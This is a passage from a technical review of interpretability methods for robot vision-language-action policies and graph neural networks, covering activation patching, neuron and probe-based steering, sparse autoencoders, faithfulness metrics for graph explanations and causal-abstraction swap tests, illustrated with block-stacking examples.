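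LIBERO-Goal pairs one scene with ten goals, and removing the instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. In a smaller batch of trials without an instruction, patching in activations of the vision-language part from runs with the correct instruction raised success from 6% to 80%. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that vision dominates, but the patched activations contained information about the instruction as well as the image. On LIBERO-Spatial, the same patch raised success from 62% to 78%, a difference that could be due to chance with 50 trials per condition.

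A more precise experiment replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and then edited only the activations at the positions of those words. The edit added a single vector, which the researchers had computed by comparing runs with the true instruction and runs with the filler. At layer 2 of π0.5's vision-language part, it led the policy to complete the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with:

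- 139 with the true instruction
- 12 with the filler alone
- 6 with a random vector of the same size
- 2 with the vector for a different task

An initial attempt at layers 9 and 13 failed, so the policy apparently processes the instruction in earlier layers. Similar edits restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

This is much better evidence about what the policy uses than the injection at layers 16 and 17, because the rest of the network still has to turn the goal and the camera image into a movement. But each vector stands for a whole task, so it may change the object, the destination and the type of movement together. The researchers also computed and tested each vector in the same scene, so the policy could respond by going to a remembered place.

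Grant and colleagues also labelled neurons in OpenVLA-OFT with concepts, including "in" and "on". In the last layer, they labelled 7,245 of the 11,008 neurons "in" and 6,727 "on". At least 2,964 neurons therefore have both labels, so a label is weak evidence of which relation a neuron represents, if any.

### Inverted direction words

Wulff and Cangelosi used patching to find where instructions affect the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks and changed only the instruction. Some changes reversed a direction, such as "the left plate" to "the right plate". Others replaced a word with a synonym or a broader term, named an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleted the instruction.

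Their measure $M$ was the policy's training loss, which is the squared difference between the movement it predicted and the demonstrated one. Patching every layer separately takes a lot of computation, so they first estimated each effect from the gradient of the loss:

$$E(\ell) \approx \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{changed}}\big) \cdot \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{changed}}} M$$

In GR00T N1.7, inverting direction words in the instruction had some of the largest estimated effects, particularly in layers 3, 5 and 7. Naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual patching on a subset of layers.

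Wulff and Cangelosi found that the inverted words changed the overall geometry of GR00T N1.7's activations comparatively little. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether inputs with similar activations before a change still have similar activations afterwards. They suggest that "left" and "right" have similar internal vectors because they occur in similar contexts, but that the action expert is very sensitive to the small difference between them. If so, a measure of overall similarity could easily miss a representation that matters for spatial relations.

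However, instructions without a direction word could not be part of this test, so the results for direction words and for synonyms come from different mixes of tasks, which may explain some of the contrast. The pattern was also unclear in π0.5, where the correlation between estimated and actual effects was only 0.09. For direction words, the two methods disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

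The experiment shows that direction words influence the action, but not that the policy understands them. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a policy that understands it should depart from the demonstration, which raises the loss. But the loss could also rise because the new sentence was unfamiliar and disrupted the policy. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have to compare the new action with a demonstration of reaching for the right plate, or let the robot act and see where it goes.

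### Steering speed, grasps and objects

Steering experiments make more specific predictions about the robot's behaviour. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered policies through individual neurons. Part of each transformer layer outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors $w_i$, one for each neuron, with weights $f_i(x)$ that depend on the input. The researchers identified the words that each vector makes more likely, and grouped neurons whose words suggested ideas such as "slow" or "up". Setting all neurons in a group $S$ to the same value $\alpha$ changes the layer's output by

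$$\sum_{i \in S}\big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\,w_i$$

In OpenVLA, setting the "fast" neurons made gripper movements 28% larger on average than setting the "slow" neurons did. Setting the "up" neurons had a clear effect when done in all layers or only in late ones, but almost none when done only in early layers. In a test of π0-FAST on a real arm, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. The "slow" neurons produced the smallest predicted movements, although the arm carried out only the unsteered actions in that test. The "high" neurons, the "fast" neurons and random neurons all made little difference.

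These interventions changed the gripper's speed and height. An "up" neuron that raises the gripper doesn't necessarily represent which block is above another, so changing it wouldn't test whether the policy uses above(x, y).

Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 with the directions from their linear probes. They chose an allowed range for a property, such as how high the robot lifts an object. If the probe's estimate $\hat{c}$ is outside this range and $c$ is the nearest allowed value, the smallest change that corrects the estimate is

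$$u = (c - \hat{c})\,\frac{w}{|w|^2}$$

The method adds $u$ to every token at the chosen layer and changes nothing if the estimate is already within the range. It kept the lift below 10 cm or above 20 cm much more often than the unmodified policy did. The researchers also used it to control the grasp and the choice of object. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted, compared with a changed instruction and with Häon and colleagues' method:

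| Intended behaviour | No steering | Changed instruction | Neuron steering | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle by its base, not its top | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug by its handle, not its rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Take a banana, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Take a glass bowl, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The bottle test was run in a simulator, and the other three used a real arm. Grasping a bottle by its base comes closest to a spatial relation, because it concerns the gripper's position relative to part of an object. But the two grasps also differ in gripper height, so the probe may have found a direction for height. The last two tests changed which object the robot took, not how the objects were arranged.

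Other researchers look for directions to steer without choosing a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate activations as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large set, each with a strength $z_i$. These directions are called features. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features whose strength changed at recurring moments in the gripper's path, such as a grasp. They then multiplied the strengths of a chosen set $S$ by $\alpha$, which gives

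$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$$

This formula keeps the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, which can be essential. Replacing OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, without changing any features, cut success from 68.0% to almost zero at three of four layers and to 34.8% at the other.

Changing single features lowered OpenVLA's success. In π0.5, changing features in the vision-language part had little effect, but changing features in the action expert caused failure for almost every set selected by feature scores. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions can't cleanly isolate causal variables. Their method also finds candidate events from the gripper's motion alone, so it would miss a relation that changes while the gripper's path stays the same.

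*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) comes closest to testing a relation. It compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with a version whose features each consist of several directions, which suits properties such as a position in space. The test scenes had one object at each end of a table. The researchers asked for one object and edited the policy's activations so that it would reach for the other. They did this at three places:

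| What they edited | What the edit changed | Share of the patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| The object's name, at layer 3 | Which object the policy looked for | 83.8% |
| Image tokens, at layer 7 | Where the policy perceived the objects | 84.6% |
| The token that the action is read from, at layer 23 | The target's position | 99.7% |

The last column compares each edit with a patch that replaced all the activations at the same place. The edits used about 2, 20 and 1 of the new features, respectively, and the researchers tested them on 52 combinations of scene and instruction not used to select the features.

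They also applied the edit to the object's name while a robot carried out whole tasks. The robot reached for the substituted object in all 60 trials and put it in a basket in 93.3% of them. The objects and the basket had new positions in every trial, so the robot can't have been following a fixed path to a remembered place. The policy must have used the edited identity to find the substituted object in the camera image. This is good evidence that VLAs don't generally work by the kind of replay that Grant and colleagues observed.

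The edit to the image tokens shows that the policy uses perceived positions, but not whether it computes a relation from them. If a policy perceives the apple and banana in each other's places, left-of(apple, banana) changes along with both positions. A policy that represents only the two positions would respond to the edit in the same way.

### Flipping a relation without moving the objects

An experiment to separate the effect of the relation from that of the coordinates would flip on(x, y) inside the policy while keeping the encoded coordinates fixed. The stacking minimal pair has a suitable scene: yellow is on blue, red is on white, and the instruction is to fetch blue. Without intervention, the policy should remove yellow first.

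The experimenter needs a probe for on(yellow, blue) and others for the coordinates of all four blocks. Let $w$ be the direction for the relation, and let the rows of a matrix $C$ be independent directions for the coordinates. Buurmeijer and colleagues' formula would change the relation's score, but it might change the coordinates too. To prevent this, the change $u$ has to satisfy $w \cdot u = \delta$, where $\delta$ is the desired change in the score, and $Cu = 0$. The smallest such change is

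$$u = \delta\,\frac{Pw}{w \cdot Pw}, \qquad P = I - C^\top (CC^\top)^{-1} C$$

The matrix $P$ removes whatever the coordinate probes can read. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. A coordinate probe reads the first, and the relation's score is three times the first plus four times the second. To raise the score by 2, the unconstrained formula adds 0.24 to the first number and 0.32 to the second, which shifts the decoded coordinate. The constrained formula leaves the first number unchanged and adds 0.5 to the second.

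The method fails if $Pw$ is zero, because the relation's score then depends only on the coordinates. This means the method can't be applied to a probe for left-of(x, y) that only subtracts one position from another, but a linear probe that detects stacking across varied layouts must use information beyond the coordinates.

The experimenter could then change one or more relations and record which block the gripper approaches first:

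| Change to the activations | If the policy uses the relation | If it uses only coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yellow | Yellow |
| Make on(yellow, blue) false | Blue | Yellow |
| Make on(yellow, blue) false and on(red, blue) true | Red | Yellow |
| Make on(red, white) false | Yellow | Yellow |
| Random change of the same size | Yellow | Yellow |

The most convincing result would be for the robot to reach for red. The instruction mentions blue, so a damaged policy might go straight to blue, but it would be unlikely to choose red. The gripper should also arrive at red's actual position. As a further check, the experimenter could make the same change and ask for yellow by name. If the robot still grasps yellow accurately, the change probably left the coordinates intact, including any information about them that the linear probes couldn't read.

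The change has to come early enough for later layers to use it, so the last two layers of the action expert would be too late. If the robot still reaches for yellow, that would be weaker evidence than a switch to red, because the policy might store the relation in several places or recompute it from the unchanged coordinates. Such redundancy may be common in VLAs, since Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. Repeating the change at several consecutive layers would make it harder for the policy to restore the original relation.

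## When is a readable rule a faithful explanation?

"Pick the highest block and place it in the lowest free goal" is easy to read and gives a correct move at every step of Lin and colleagues' single-tower task, but neither fact shows that their policy follows it. A different rule could produce the same moves, and a list of important edges and inputs isn't enough to determine which rule the policy uses. Researchers have proposed many tests of whether an explanation describes what a network does. Most check something weaker, and even the strictest can give a false positive.

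### Convincing, accurate or faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can also agree with the model's decisions, a property often called fidelity. To measure fidelity for the stacking rule, an experimenter runs the rule and the policy on the same scenes and counts how often they choose the same block and goal. Faithfulness also requires that the policy compare heights and look for the lowest free goal.

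Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. They also advise against using correct answers to score explanations, since an explanation should cover the model's mistakes too. For example, when Lin and colleagues' GCN was trained on five demonstrations, it selected the lowest goal even if that goal was full. For that network, "use the lowest goal" is a less sensible rule than "use the lowest free goal", but probably a more faithful one.

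An explanation can help its users and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, because highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

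Treating agreement between a rule and a policy as a sign of faithfulness relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that this assumption is hard to apply to language models, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. VLAs that generate movements from random noise have the same problem, so an experimenter should fix the noise or compare many runs.

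### Two rules that fit the same towers

An invented policy shows how far agreement can mislead. Let $z$ be a block's level in its stack, counted from 1, and $x$ its distance from the left end of the table in block widths. The policy gives each unplaced block the score $z - x$ and takes the block with the highest score. The stacks stand at $x = 0$, 5 and 10, and the choice of goal doesn't matter here. Two readable rules might describe this policy:

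- the height rule: take the highest block, or the leftmost of those that tie
- the clear-block rule: take the leftmost block that has nothing on it

Single towers of three, four and five blocks require 12 choices in total, and both rules match the policy on all 12. With three stacks of three blocks, the rules part. The table shows which stack each one takes from:

| Blocks left (left, middle, right) | Policy | Height rule | Clear-block rule |
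|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | Left | Left | Left |
| 2, 3, 3 | Left | Middle | Left |
| 1, 3, 3 | Left | Middle | Left |
| 0, 3, 3 | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| 0, 2, 3 | Middle | Right | Middle |
| 0, 1, 3 | Middle | Right | Middle |
| 0, 0, 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| 0, 0, 2 | Right | Right | Right |
| 0, 0, 1 | Right | Right | Right |

The height rule agrees with the policy on five of these nine choices. Its agreement over all 21 choices is 81%, because the rule and the policy can't disagree when there is only one tower.

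The clear-block rule scores 100% on the original 21 choices, but the policy never computes whether a block has anything on it. In those choices, it takes from the leftmost stack because the stacks are farther apart than they are tall, so no test on them could have revealed the difference. If a single block stands on the left and a tower of seven in the middle, the left stack scores 1 − 0 = 1 and the middle stack scores 7 − 5 = 2, so the policy takes from the middle, while the rule predicts the left.

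An experimenter who suspects such a difference has to build scenes where the rules disagree. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) does this for graph networks that recognise shapes. The method generates a typical graph for each class, and some of these graphs did not match the true shape, which suggested that the network relied on cues that were only partly correct. The paper then tests the network on graphs built with misleading patterns. For eight such patterns, the network misclassified a large portion of the graphs as containing a shape called House-X.

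### Rules in words for a whole network

Language models can write rules that explain an entire graph network. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that classify the nodes of large graphs, such as papers in a citation network. It first selects exemplars, which are nodes whose activations resemble those of many other nodes in the same predicted class. For each exemplar, a language model writes a short Python function that should return "true" for similar nodes and "false" for others. The language model revises the function using the cases the function got wrong, then translates it into ordinary language.

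The rules agreed with the networks' predictions on 78% to 93% of test nodes, depending on the dataset. Earlier methods, which look for repeated shapes, reached 22% to 56% where they produced a usable rule. In one dataset, the rule for inactive users described them as connecting mostly to other inactive users, although they actually connect mostly to active ones. The mismatch came from an error in the network, which was labelling the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too, so a test of plausibility would have counted against a rule that reflected the network's behaviour.

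The rules may still differ from the networks' computations. The language model writes them from a summary of each node's neighbourhood that includes the classes the network predicts for the neighbours, but the network doesn't take those predictions as input. A rule such as "most of its neighbours are predicted inactive" can therefore match the output closely while describing a step that the network never performs. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain the mechanism in detail.

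They also asked 60 people to compare explanations in words with pictures of the relevant part of the graph. People preferred the words in 200 of 300 comparisons. The words and picture in each comparison gave the same explanation, so the result shows only a preference for format. The participants didn't have to judge whether an explanation was accurate, and nothing in the study suggests that they would prefer an accurate rule to an inaccurate one.

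Asking people or models to predict behaviour is more informative than asking which explanation they prefer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a language model's explanation of its own decision helps an observer predict the model's other decisions. The explanations helped, and they contained information that the model's inputs and outputs alone did not reveal, but some misled the observer. A prediction test would reveal the flaw in the clear-block rule only if the new scenes included something like the seven-block tower.

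### Scoring part of a graph

When an explanation is a set of edges or nodes, researchers usually score it by changing the graph and running the network again. Let $F(G)$ be the network's output on the full graph, $G_S$ the part named by the explanation, and $G \setminus G_S$ the rest. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, by Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, uses these measures:

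$$Fid_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)|, \qquad Fid_- = |F(G) - F(G_S)|$$

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = 1 - \exp\big(-KL(F(G)\,\|\,F(G_S))\big)$$

Positive fidelity, $Fid_+$, measures whether an explanation is necessary, and is high if removing the explanation changes the output. Negative fidelity, $Fid_-$, measures whether the explanation is sufficient, and should be low because the explanation alone should reproduce the output. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also argues that a good explanation should be both sufficient and necessary. $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

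The made-up policy from the earlier three-block example shows how these scores behave. Red sits on blue and blue on green, and each block's score is the sum of its height differences from the blocks it shares an edge with. The full graph gives red a probability of 0.95. For each edge, the scores based on red's probability are:

| Edge in the explanation | Red's probability with only this edge | $Fid_-$ | Red's probability without this edge | $Fid_+$ | Unfaithfulness |
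|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Red–blue | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Blue–green | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

GNNExplainer's objective rewards only sufficiency. As computed in that example, it equals

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(P) + KL(P\,\|\,P_S)$$

where $P$ contains the original probabilities $p_k$ and $P_S$ the probabilities $q_k$ from the reduced graph. For the red–green edge, this is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. The entropy $H(P)$ is the same for every explanation, so the method picks the one with the lowest divergence, which is also the one with the lowest unfaithfulness. At no point does it remove the explanation and check whether the choice changes. Here the red–green edge happens to have the highest $Fid_+$ too, but the objective doesn't guarantee that.

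A low unfaithfulness score therefore shows only that the explanation is enough to reproduce the output. It also isn't independent evidence for an explanation from GNNExplainer, which has already optimised the same quantity.

### A minimal explanation with zero faithfulness

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, combine sufficiency and necessity in one score. Let $s$ be the share of changes outside the explanation that alter the decision, and $n$ the share of changes to the explanation itself that do so. Then

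$$Suf = e^{-s}, \qquad Nec = 1 - e^{-n}, \qquad Faith = \frac{2\,Suf \cdot Nec}{Suf + Nec}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $n = 0.6$, sufficiency is 0.90, necessity 0.45 and faithfulness 0.60. If changing the explanation never alters the decision, necessity and faithfulness are both zero, however sufficient the explanation is.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that this can happen to the smallest possible explanation. Their example classifier checks whether a graph has any edges. In a graph with several edges, one edge is enough to explain the answer "yes", but removing that edge doesn't change the answer, so faithfulness is zero. Something similar happens if red and yellow lie side by side on a wide blue block. "The robot left blue alone because red was on it" gives a sufficient reason, but removing red doesn't change what the robot does, since yellow still covers blue.

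The measures can therefore give conflicting results. Removing the red–green edge in the table gives a seemingly decent $Fid_+$ of 0.29, but red remains the most likely block, so a measure that counts only changed decisions gives a necessity of zero. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* finds more generally that an explanation can score well on one faithfulness measure and badly on another.

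Minimal explanations can also fail to distinguish between rules. Azzolin and colleagues compare a classifier that checks whether some edge exists with one that checks whether every node has an edge. The smallest explanation for either classifier is a single edge on any graph where both output "yes", and a single node where both output "no". Someone who saw every such explanation could not tell which classifier they explained.

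The smallest explanation is more reliable when the question is whether some pattern is present, because it stays sufficient whatever else from the scene is added back. "Is something on the red block?" is such a question. But the usual reason for picking up a block is that nothing is on it, which is a claim about every other block, so the guarantee doesn't cover that reason.

### What deleting an edge does to a complete graph

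All these scores depend on how the network responds to a graph with parts removed. Lin and colleagues trained their policy only on complete graphs, in which each of the six nodes in a three-block scene has five neighbours. Their explainer keeps three edges, so a node has one neighbour on average and some may have none. A single remaining neighbour then counts five times as much as before in the network that averages messages, while the total shrinks in networks that add them up. The policy may therefore change its choice only because the input is unlike its training data.

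*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting edges can change the explanation itself. The paper studies graph neural networks that produce an explanation as part of each prediction. When such a network runs again on its own explanation, it may highlight different edges, because masking some edges changes the messages it uses to score the rest. On a standard benchmark, the edges that mattered usually kept their scores, while the scores of some irrelevant edges changed. Strong pressure to keep explanations short made even the important edges' scores unstable, and accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81%. Tai and colleagues correct explanations by lowering the score of any edge whose score changes on the second run.

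*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) takes another approach. It trains new networks to rely on the nodes an explanation highlights, then measures how well they do on data unlike the training data. Explanations score higher when they identify what determines the correct answer. This is useful in chemistry, but it doesn't measure faithfulness to the original network. If a stacking policy relies on height, a faithful explanation should identify height, even though a new policy trained on height alone would fail when the highest block is the wrong one.

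With a robot, an experimenter can change the scene instead of deleting parts of the graph. Moving a block 4 cm changes its coordinates but leaves every node connected to every other. If the new scene resembles those in training, a change in the policy's choice is much more likely to reflect what the policy relies on than a change caused by deletion.

### Explainers for robot teams

Kailas and colleagues scored explainers on policies whose graphs are also complete. Each node is a robot, and its messages tell the others what it observes. The tasks were to reach assigned goals without sensing the other robots, to pass through a narrow gap in formation, and to find a landmark together. Teams had three, four or five robots, which gives nine combinations of task and team size. The researchers compared:

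- GraphMask, which either keeps or drops each edge
- GNNExplainer, which gives each edge a strength between 0 and 1
- AttentionExplainer, which simply presents the policy's attention weights as the explanation

GNNExplainer generally had the largest gap between positive and negative fidelity, followed by AttentionExplainer and then GraphMask. GraphMask also tended to have the worst unfaithfulness scores. AttentionExplainer was slightly better than GNNExplainer on that measure in five of the nine combinations and slightly worse in the other four.

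The researchers then changed how the policies train. They added a penalty to the training loss $L$ for spreading attention $\alpha$ widely:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

$H(\alpha)$ is 1.61 when a robot divides its attention equally among five robots and 0 when it attends to only one. With this penalty, AttentionExplainer became the best method on both measures. Results for GNNExplainer were mixed. GraphMask's unfaithfulness fell, but the gap between its two fidelity scores didn't noticeably change.

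Kailas and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduces performance little or not at all, which holds for most of their results. In the passage task with four robots, however, the success rate rose from 0.69 to 1.00 while the average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1, and a larger share of runs had collisions between robots. The penalty also produces a different policy, so while it may be a good way to build a policy that is easier to explain, it can't explain one that already exists.

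Even a perfect score here wouldn't amount to a rule, because it wouldn't show whether the sender's position, speed or goal made a message important.

### Explanations that only signal the answer

In graph neural networks with built-in explanations, one part of the network selects a piece of the graph, and another part makes the prediction from that piece alone. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selected piece can still be irrelevant to the decision, so we may still have to guess what the network used.

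In their example, a graph contains red and blue nodes, and the network must decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selecting part can count the red and blue nodes, then select violet if there are more blue nodes and green otherwise. The predicting part only has to read the selected node's colour. The network is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node. A stacking policy with this design could likewise highlight the leftmost goal whenever red should move and the rightmost whenever blue should, even if neither goal had influenced the choice.

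The researchers deliberately trained three types of network to do this on four datasets. Accuracy stayed close to normal in most cases, and in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 of at least 0.92. They then tested how often existing measures would reject these explanations as unfaithful. On the red-and-blue task, a sufficiency measure that swaps in the rest of another graph rejected at most 3%. On a molecule dataset, positive fidelity rejected only 4% to 5%.

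Their own measure, the extension sufficiency test, starts from the explanation $R$ and adds back many different combinations of the other nodes and edges:

$$EST(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the whole network and $d$ measures how much the output changes. For example, adding back only blue nodes can turn a "no" into a "yes", which shows that the green node was not a sufficient reason. The test rejected 94% to 100% of the planted explanations on molecules and images of digits, but only about half on the red-and-blue task. Running more trials on that task raised the rate to about 65%. The test can also reject a faithful explanation if the partial graphs are too unlike the training data.

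Such explanations also appeared when nobody had planted them. After ordinary training on the red-and-blue task, the test rejected 59% to 87% of explanations, depending on the network, and some highlighted only the green or violet node. Other networks did much better, including one that recognised digits. It highlighted the digit itself, and the test rejected only 2% of its explanations. A built-in explanation therefore needs the same checks as any other.

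### Swapping the variables of a rule

The tests so far ask which inputs matter. Causal abstraction tests the steps of the rule itself, by checking whether they correspond to steps inside the network:

1. Write the rule as a small program with intermediate variables, such as clear(red) for "nothing is on red".
2. Match each variable to some part of the network's activations.
3. Run the network on a base scene, but replace the matched part with its value from a source scene. This is activation patching aimed at one variable.
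4. Make the same replacement in the program, and compare its choice with the network's.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements for which the two choices agree. It should be 100% if the rule's intermediate steps are right and matched correctly.

The clear-block rule fails this test, even though it agreed with the invented policy on all 21 choices. In the base scene, red is on blue in the left stack and yellow is on white in the middle one, and both the rule and the policy take red. The source scene is the same except that green sits on red. Copying clear(red) = false from the source scene into the rule leaves yellow as the only clear block, so the rule now takes yellow. In the policy, only red's score affects the choice, and that score is 2 − 0 = 2 in both scenes, so the policy still takes red after the score is copied.

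A variable can correspond to several units together. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, describes a small network that checks whether two inputs are equal. One unit computes how far the first input exceeds the second, the other computes the reverse, and negative results become zero. If the inputs are equal, both units are zero. If they differ, one unit is still zero, so the experimenter must replace the values of both units together to change "equal" into "different".

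In larger networks, a variable may be spread over thousands of units. Researchers then look for an invertible function $\phi$ that transforms the activations $h$ so that a few coordinates hold only that variable. They replace those coordinates in $\phi(h_{\text{base}})$ with the ones from $\phi(h_{\text{source}})$ and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to activations. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains $\phi$ by gradient descent so that the network's choices after the replacement match the choices given by the rule.

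### Can the matching be made to fit any rule?

Because the matching is trained to succeed, a match may not show that the network works like the program. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, any network can match any program that solves the same task. The proof makes several assumptions, including that every layer retains all the information in the input and that some activation can produce each possible output.

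The invented policy shows how this could happen. Its activations include the positions of all blocks, so a complicated enough $\phi$ could detect that green is on red in the source scene and lower red's score in the base scene. The policy would then take yellow, as the clear-block rule requires. But $\phi$, not the policy, would have computed the relation, just as a powerful probe can compute on(red, blue) from raw coordinates.

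The problem also arises in practice. With flexible matching, a small network with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of more than 80% on an equality task. Language models with random weights reached 100% on a task about who receives an object in a sentence. Two small trained models that had failed to learn the task could also be matched to the program.

One reply is to allow only linear functions for $\phi$. Sutter and colleagues found in their language experiments that the success of linear matchings rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But they couldn't give a formal reason to prefer linear matchings, and some networks are known to encode information nonlinearly.

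Another reply is that a matching should work on cases it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible matching failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that the question of which matchings to accept is best explored alongside generalisation and prediction. For a stacking policy, an experimenter could train $\phi$ on towers of three to five blocks, test it on three-stack scenes with new colours and positions, and repeat the procedure on an untrained policy. I see no reason in these results to give up the swap test, but a high score without such controls is weak evidence.

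Linear matchings can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a swap can link two unrelated parts of a network. Suppose one number in a policy's activations, $a$, is +1 when red is clear and −1 when it is covered, but no later layer uses it. The arm takes red only if another number, $b$, is positive. In the base scene, red is covered, so $a = -1$. In the source scene, red is clear, so $a = 1$. In both scenes $b = -0.5$, so the policy leaves red alone.

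Suppose the matching treats the sum $a + b$ as clear(red) and keeps the difference $a - b$ fixed. The swap raises the sum from −1.5 to 0.5 while the difference stays at −0.5. This gives $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, so the arm takes red. The swap has only carried unused information into the number that controls the arm, which makes the policy look as though it acts on whether red is clear. The researchers found such false matches in language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

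In this example, changing only $a$ would expose the error, because the arm would still leave red alone. In a real network, it is harder to establish that two directions are independent. A swap test on a VLA should include this control, because the VLA may contain information about stacking that it never uses.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be faithful for every input, and they propose asking how faithful it is and for which inputs. For single towers, the height rule is a faithful explanation of the invented policy's choice. All blocks in a tower have the same $x$, so the policy's score $z - x$ ranks them by height alone. If red is at the top and the experimenter copies in its height from a scene where it was at the bottom, both the rule and the policy switch to the next block down. With three stacks, the height rule matches only five of the policy's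 nine choices. The clear-block rule matches all nine, but nothing in the policy corresponds to "clear" in either kind of scene.

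## Does building relations into a policy settle the matter?

Engineers can design a policy that computes with relations such as "clear" or "on" from the start, rather than searching a trained network for them. Such a policy might use logical rules, classifiers that feed a planner, movements relative to another object, or sentences generated before it acts. These designs are easier to read than an ordinary network, but the readable part may not determine the action, and a relation may not mean what its name suggests.

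### Policies made of rules

In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) trained a policy made of logical rules. A program gives the policy the facts that are true in the scene, written with on(X, Y) and top(X), which means that X is the top block of its column. Before training, templates generate many candidate rules, each with a weight. The policy applies all the candidates several times, in proportion to their weights, to compute a confidence between 0 and 1 for every possible move. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights until, ideally, one candidate for each rule has nearly all the weight.

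In one task, the policy had to gather four scattered blocks into a single column. It learned these rules, including four helper predicates of its own:

| Weight | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.964 | pred1(X, Y) ← on(X, Z), top(Y) | X is a block, and Y is at the top of a column |
| 0.970 | pred2(X) ← on(X, Y), isFloor(Y) | X stands on the floor |
| 0.923 | pred4(X, Y) ← pred2(X), pred1(Y, X) | X stands on the floor with nothing on it, and Y is a block |
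| 0.960 | pred3(X) ← on(X, Y), pred1(Y, X) | X is at the top of a column of at least two blocks |
| 0.903 | move(X, Y) ← pred3(Y), pred4(X, Y) | Move a free block from the floor to the top of such a column |

Suppose red sits on blue, and green stands beside them on the floor. Red satisfies pred3 because it rests on blue, blue rests on something too, and red is at the top. Green satisfies pred4 because it stands on the floor with nothing on it. The last rule therefore puts green on red.

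Reading the rules also reveals a flaw, which Jiang and Luo point out. When every block is on the floor, no column is two blocks high, so no rule applies and the policy moves at random. The training task starts in this state. Only 12 of the 25 possible moves start a column, so the policy wastes about one move on average, which lowers its reward by 0.02. This accounts for most of the difference between its average return of 0.910 and the optimum of 0.940.

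With seven blocks, the rules still averaged 0.828, against an optimum of 0.880. An ordinary neural network scored −0.980, meaning it never finished, although it had learned the four-block task perfectly. But the network received a grid of block positions instead of ground atoms, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of having the relations as input.

The readable rules decide the action here, because each move's probability depends only on the confidences they produce, except that any probability left over when those confidences add up to less than 1 is split evenly among the moves. But the policy did not learn "on" or "top" from observations. Jiang and Luo had to supply top(X) separately because their rule language has no "not" and so can't define a top block as one that nothing rests on. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes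 a related method by Payani and Fekri that starts from images, but they trained and tested it with only four and five blocks.

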